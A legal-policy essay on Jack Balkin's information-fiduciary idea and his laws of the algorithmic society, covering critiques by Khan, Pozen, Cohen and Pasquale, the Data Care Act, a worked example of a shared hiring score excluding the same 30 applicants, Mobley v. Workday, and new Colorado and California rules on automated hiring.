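The idea met almost no academic criticism until 2019, when Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School published *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They set out to disrupt what they called an emerging consensus, and used Facebook as their main example.

Their best-known objection is about divided loyalty. Facebook was incorporated in Delaware, and its directors already owed fiduciary duties to its shareholders, who can profit from things that harm users, such as addiction. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen quoted a Delaware court's statement that directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end" within the limits of their legal discretion. He predicted that users would lose whenever the law left directors a choice.

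Balkin replied in 2020 that the two sets of duties are fully consistent. Andrew Tuch explains in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the company would owe the new duty to users while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders, and that directors may not pursue profit by having the company break the law. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock have shareholders and also owe fiduciary duties to the investors they advise, and Tuch finds no court, regulator or scholar who thinks this is incompatible with corporate law.

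Tuch is right about the law, but Pozen's prediction still holds wherever the duty is vague. Directors have to use their own judgement to apply a rule against behaving like a con artist, and they will usually favour the people who can replace them. They would have nothing to decide if the rule simply banned selling recordings to insurers. More recently, *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, by Serwin, Richards and colleagues, extends the idea of loyalty over data to corporate law, the field this objection came from.

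Khan and Pozen also doubted that Facebook could put users first while advertisers were its only paying customers, and noted that Balkin had ruled out dismantling that business. In 2016 he and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard had proposed a "grand bargain", under which companies that chose to become fiduciaries would escape many state privacy laws. Pozen called it "a raw deal for the public". By 2020 Balkin was asking for more, writing that the fiduciary model would "transform existing business models". That answers the objection but makes the proposal much less attractive to the companies. Mark Zuckerberg had expressed interest in the earlier version.

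Another objection is that Facebook is not like a doctor. A doctor has expertise and needs to know the patient's symptoms, while Facebook collects people's data in exchange for access to a network. This objection is persuasive about Facebook but less so about a home assistant, which gives its owner individual answers, often on matters she knows little about, and has to process what she says to do so. It becomes persuasive again if the company combines the recordings with her shopping history or keeps them for years, because answering a question about a cough requires neither.

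Khan and Pozen add that patients understand the basic terms of seeing a doctor, while surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits. This does not seem to count against the duty, since Balkin wants the law to impose it because users cannot see what companies do. Their ignorance is a better reason not to let a company escape the duty with a consent form. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who had proposed a version of the idea before Balkin, complains on the TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took it "far too literally". He had meant to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not to apply that law directly.

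Khan and Pozen's argument about free speech is stronger. As Pozen reads *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court denied that professional speech may be treated differently from other speech. He adds that even the cases most helpful to Balkin emphasise a close personal relationship, which Facebook cannot have with billions of users.

Balkin's 2020 essay suggests another route, based on the broad immunity that online companies have for what their users post. He argues that the First Amendment does not require all of this immunity, and that the government could treat it as a subsidy. In return, companies would accept fiduciary duties, let other applications that accept the same duties work with theirs, and let regulators inspect their algorithms. This would give the government strong leverage over Facebook, which publishes what its users write, but less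 over the maker of a home assistant, because much of what an assistant says comes from the company's own system.

The 2020 version would also protect more people, because a company would owe fiduciary duties to anyone whose data it collects. In 2018 Balkin had tied those duties to a contract or something like one, so a visitor who coughed in the kitchen would have had to rely on his laws for the general public.

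Julie Cohen, who teaches law at Georgetown, raises a different doubt in *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions*. She points out that doctors, lawyers and priests worked on a small scale and at a human pace, and that the relationship assumed two people who could understand each other's needs. Platforms make automatic decisions about huge numbers of people in real time, and Cohen thinks Balkin's proposal ignores this difference. She is nearly as critical of the antitrust remedies that Khan favours, which deal with a company's size but barely address personalisation.

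A company can meet some of the duties as easily for ten million people as for one, for example by refusing to sell their recordings. Giving good advice is harder at that scale, because no employee knows what would be good for this particular owner and her cough. The company would have to design the assistant to give unbiased answers and then test whether they favour its partners. This is more like the duty of careful design that Ayres and Balkin propose for chatbots than a doctor's judgment about a patient. Regulators would have trouble enforcing it without the power to inspect algorithms, so that part of Balkin's bargain is more important than it looks.

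Khan and Pozen worried more broadly that a mild reform would displace stronger ones, such as breaking up dominant firms or banning some of the ways they earn money. Balkin answers that privacy law and competition law each address problems that the other leaves unsolved. Pozen accepts that the reforms could be combined in theory but doubts that they would be in practice. Congress has passed neither the mild reform nor the stronger ones, so his fear has not yet been tested.

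### The Data Care Act

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and other Democrats introduced the Data Care Act in December 2018. Pozen remarked in *Balkanization on Balkinization* that it would write Balkin's scholarship into the US Code. The sponsors compared online companies with doctors, lawyers and bankers and used the term "fiduciary duty" in *Klobuchar, Schatz, Senators Introduce Legislation to Protect Personal Data Online* (Office of Senator Klobuchar, 2018). When they reintroduced the bill, *Senator Hassan, Colleagues Reintroduce Legislation to Protect People's Personal Data Online* (Office of Senator Hassan) referred to an "explicit duty" instead. The bill would require companies to secure identifying data and tell users promptly about breaches involving sensitive information. It would also bar them from using the data in ways that harm users and require them to extend these duties to third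 parties who receive it.

Schatz and twelve colleagues, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them, introduced the current version, S. 3570, on 18 December 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570*. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. The bill would let the Federal Trade Commission make and enforce rules, let state attorneys general sue, and bar companies from using contracts to waive users' rights, according to Congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025*. In September 2026 Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress, still listed it in committee with no vote scheduled. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

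During the debate over Khan and Pozen's article, Harold Feld observed in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law. He thought the idea more useful as a framework for legislation.

The bill would impose weaker duties than the word "fiduciary" suggests. According to Modern Action, it would ban uses and disclosures of data that seriously harm users or that a reasonable person would find shocking. That would probably rule out the sale to the insurer but allow a paid recommendation for a slightly more expensive cough syrup. Richards and Hartzog (2022) write in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that legislators could impose full fiduciary duties, which would protect people most but could make collecting and using data very costly for companies, or a less demanding duty of loyalty, which can still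 be substantial.

### When the assistant does the shopping

The bill's duties concern data, but an assistant that also spends its owner's money can keep her information safe and still serve her badly. In 2015 Balkin already had in mind a smart home that orders groceries. If the company programs it to buy from whichever shop pays the highest commission, the owner pays more for her food, even though nobody outside the transaction learns what she eats.

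Someone who agrees to buy goods on another person's behalf generally has a legal duty of loyalty to that person and may not take a secret commission from the seller. If that standard carries over to AI agents, as Ayres and Balkin propose for fiduciaries, the company could not take the commission without the owner's informed agreement. Balkin asked much less of digital companies in 2018, when he was thinking mainly of businesses that hold people's data. The stricter standard seems right for purchases, because the owner has handed over a decision as well as information.

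The company could answer that it sells a tool, which the owner uses to do her own shopping. That is believable if she chooses the brand and the shop and the assistant only places the order, but much less so if she only said that the house had run out of coffee.

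## A hiring score used by many employers: duties to the public

A job applicant has usually made no agreement with the firm whose software scores her CV and may never learn its name, whereas the owner of a home assistant chose the device and agreed to the company's terms. Balkin raised this problem in 2018, using applicants for jobs, credit and mortgages as examples. These applicants are strangers to the business that judges them and have placed no trust in it, so his first law does not help them. The broader version of 2020, which gives a company fiduciary duties to anyone whose data it collects, would formally cover them, but a firm that employers pay to choose between applicants cannot be loyal to all the applicants at once.

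Balkin's second law, on duties to the general public, and his third, against algorithmic nuisance, are for these strangers.

### Smoke, smells and scores

In ordinary law, a private nuisance is an activity that spoils people's use of their land without anyone setting foot on it, such as a tannery whose smell drifts over neighboring homes. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right that everybody shares, such as the use of a clean river. Normally only public officials can sue over a public nuisance, but a private person can also sue if they have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Both kinds of nuisance create externalities, which are harms to people other than those carrying on the activity.

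A careful business can still commit a nuisance. For example, a factory may run its furnaces as cleanly as possible and still poison the river because it runs too many of them. Balkin thinks scoring people can cause harm in the same way. Ordinary negligence law applies if a company trains its model on skewed data, or designs or uses it badly. He is more interested in a model that is reasonable for the business using it. Such a model might turn away many suitable applicants but let through very few unsuitable ones, and an employer with only a few posts to fill would have no reason to mind.

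Rejected applicants mind being judged this way, particularly if other businesses use the same judgment. Businesses save money by buying databases and scores from one another, and a company might use a credit score to predict behaviour unrelated to credit. Balkin compares this to adding "just a little bit of pollutant" to a river that everyone uses. Algorithms also make judgments cheap, so businesses make more of them, including some that were once too expensive. He warns that people may start arranging their lives to suit the algorithms.

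In the abstract of his 2017 article, Balkin calls pollution a better analogy for these harms than intentional discrimination. That fits his warning about the homunculus fallacy, since a scoring program has no prejudice and the employer may have none either. But under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that shuts out a disproportionate share of a protected group can be illegal even without discriminatory intent, unless the employer can justify it. The pollution analogy therefore adds most for people whom discrimination law does not protect, such as good engineers whom a program marks down for an unusual CV layout.

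Balkin also has a constitutional reason for the analogy. His free-speech argument for regulating fiduciaries depends on their relationship with clients, so it does not cover strangers. A vendor might argue that its scores are opinions protected by the First Amendment. Balkin answers that the government may regulate the results of algorithmic decisions, such as discrimination and manipulation, even though businesses use data to produce them. This answer works better against the employer, who rejects the applicant, than against the vendor, who only sells the score.

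### Thirty people and ten employers

The harm from a shared hiring score can build up. Suppose the same 1,000 good applicants apply to ten employers that all use the same scoring tool, and the tool wrongly rejects 3% of them. Because every employer sees the same scores, the same 30 people are rejected everywhere. If each employer instead had its own equally accurate tool, and the tools made their mistakes independently, an applicant's chance of ten wrongful rejections would be 0.03 to the power of ten, which is less than one in a quadrillion.

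| Good applicants, out of 1,000 | One shared tool | Ten independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 300 | about 300 |
| People with at least one | 30 | about 263 |
| People with three or more | 30 | about 3 |
| People with ten | 30 | almost certainly none |

Suppose also that the tool saves each employer $20,000 and that failing everywhere costs a person $10,000. Together the employers gain $200,000, and the 30 people lose $300,000. No employer has a financial reason to stop using the tool, because each keeps its $20,000 and pays none of the $300,000. The third law seems to fit this situation well, since every employer may have bought the most accurate tool on the market.

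The first difficulty is measuring the harm. An inspector can take a sample from a river, but an employer can see only how the people it hired perform, not how the good applicants it rejected would have done. Each of the 30 applicants knows only that ten applications failed. The vendor could notice that the same people fail everywhere, but its customers are not paying it to look. To find the mistakes, somebody would have to interview or hire a random sample of the rejected applicants and then compare records across employers.

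Even perfect figures would not settle which costs are unjustified. The employers filled their posts, so other people got jobs that the 30 might have had, and the $300,000 leaves out what those people gained. Balkin cites the legal scholar Keith Hylton, who would impose liability for nuisance when, for instance, an activity's costs to outsiders far exceed its benefits to outsiders. The tool might pass that test, unless rejecting one person ten times does more harm than rejecting ten people once each. It probably does, since someone rejected once can try the next employer. But if being rejected everywhere cost each person only $5,000, the total loss would be $150,000, less than the employers save, and the tool would pass a simple comparison of costs and savings even though the same 30 people stayed out of work. Balkin's phrase "socially unjustified" does not settle what a court should do about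 them.

It is also hard to divide the blame. An equal split would charge each employer $30,000, which is more than it saves by using the tool. But any one of the ten could have prevented the exclusion by dropping the tool and hiring on its own judgment, assuming it had room for the 30. A court that asked what would have happened without a particular employer's choice could therefore hold each employer responsible for the whole $300,000, and collecting that from all ten would total $3 million. The vendor sold the tool to all of them and is the only company that can see the overlap. Yet Balkin's third law applies to "those who use" algorithms, which clearly covers the employers but may cover the vendor only if it runs the tool for them.

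Balkin wants companies to bear the costs they shift onto others, but his 2018 article does not choose between damages, taxes and regulation for scoring tools. Damages would suit the 30 if they knew they were in that group, though few people would sue eleven companies over $10,000. A flat tax of $30,000 on each user would probably make all ten employers drop the tool and lose the whole $200,000 in savings, when it would have been enough for one to leave. A charge that shrank as the harm shrank would avoid this, because the other nine would owe nothing once one had left, but it depends on the missing measurements. Regulation looks more practical. Regulators could require the vendor to look for people its tool rejects everywhere, and require employers to have a person reconsider some of them. That could help the 30 without anyone working out what each had lost.

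### What a rejected applicant can find out

According to Balkin's abstract, transparency, due process and accountability follow from all three laws, but in different ways. A fiduciary may owe them to its clients as part of the relationship, and other businesses may owe them as a public duty. They can also be a precaution against nuisance, since companies will find it harder to shift harm onto outsiders who can see what they are doing. And they help people get a remedy, because no one can claim for a harm they cannot discover.

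For a job applicant, transparency might mean learning that a tool scored her and what data it used. Due process would let her dispute the result before someone with the power to change it, and accountability would require an identifiable company to justify the tool and correct mistakes. These rights would work well if the vendor had confused her with somebody else. They would do less for the 30 if the data were correct and the model undervalued people like them, because an applicant who had one rejection explained would learn little about the other nine. Under the pollution analogy, a vendor could also disclose how many people its tool had rejected at every employer they applied to, much as factories report their total emissions.

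### Pasquale's fourth law

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale responded to Balkin's lecture in the same law journal, and the blogger barnoldlaw (2017) reproduces the abstract of his comment in *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics*. Pasquale describes Balkin's proposal as a kind of "regulation of regulation", familiar from administrative law, which controls how government agencies use their powers. The description suits the ten employers because, although they are private businesses, together they decide who works in their field, much as a licensing board does. Administrative law often requires such boards to give reasons and hear appeals. The description fits the pollution analogy less well, since a factory does not govern the people downstream.

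Pasquale also wanted a wider range of methods to identify algorithmic nuisance. In the hiring example, interviews might reveal that some of the 30 had given up their profession, which a comparison of savings and lost wages could easily miss.

His fourth law was meant to keep Balkin's three workable by preserving the ability to trace what a machine does to a person or company. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Jakarta Post as *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), he said that a robot or AI should belong or be attributable to a person, or to a corporation made up of persons, because "we don't know how to punish machines".

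Pasquale's 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics* sets the fourth law beside three new ones, which Squitieri lists in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*. Robots and AI should complement professionals and not replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, and should not intensify zero-sum arms races. The fourth law requires them always to indicate the identity of their creators, controllers and owners. Balkin's three laws are not on the list, although the concern with attribution comes from the comment on his lecture. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an article for Brooklyn Law School, Pasquale adds that a hacker who disables a robot's built-in constraints becomes responsible for what it then does. That would settle who is responsible if a hacker made the self-driving car swerve, provided somebody could find the hacker.

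A label would help the 30. If every rejection letter named the maker of the scoring tool, someone with ten letters would see the same name ten times. The label would not divide the $300,000, but they would know where to start asking. Squitieri mainly criticizes Pasquale for giving little detail about who would enforce the laws, and for relying too much on federal agencies when he does. Squitieri argues that states can try different approaches. Several have since done so with automated hiring.

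### Hiring law in 2026

*Mobley v. Workday* is the real case closest to the invented one. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

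More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge, Rita Lin, to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which Lin will hear on 9 March 2027.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. It argues that two different companies built the features at issue and that each customer enables and configures them, which would make them less like one shared tool. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the data contain no ages for the plaintiffs' expert to analyse. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had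 not. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

Mobley's lawsuit relies on discrimination law, so he and the others have to connect their rejections to age, race or another protected trait. The number of rejections is at most evidence of that connection. In a nuisance claim, the accumulated rejections would themselves be the wrong. Connecticut has strengthened the discrimination approach by barring employers, since October 2026, from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

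Colorado began with risk regulation, the approach Kaminski describes. Its 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments and imposed broad risk-management duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 (The National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026).

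The replacement mostly requires businesses to inform people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares it with California rules that start on the same day. In Colorado, an employer must give notice if an automated tool materially influences its hiring decisions. After a rejection, it must explain the tool's role in plain language, and the applicant can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data. The law covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, so having a recruiter make the final decision does not by itself exempt an employer. California's rules apply only where the business decides without meaningful human involvement. They go further than Colorado's by generally requiring an opt-out or a human appeal, except for a tool that an employer uses solely to judge ability to do the job, if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

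According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Colorado's attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wants a longer delay. Leniency is understandable in the first months of a new law, but focusing on intentional violations is nearly the opposite of Balkin's concern with harm that nobody intends.

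The notices resemble the transparency and due process that Balkin derives from his laws. They are also ordinary consumer protection and do not appear to come from his work. If the 30 people lived in Colorado, each could learn in January that a tool had counted against them, and could have a wrong date on a CV corrected. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that the right of correction does not cover scores or predictions, and none of the duties he describes would require anyone to notice that the same 30 people had failed at all ten employers.
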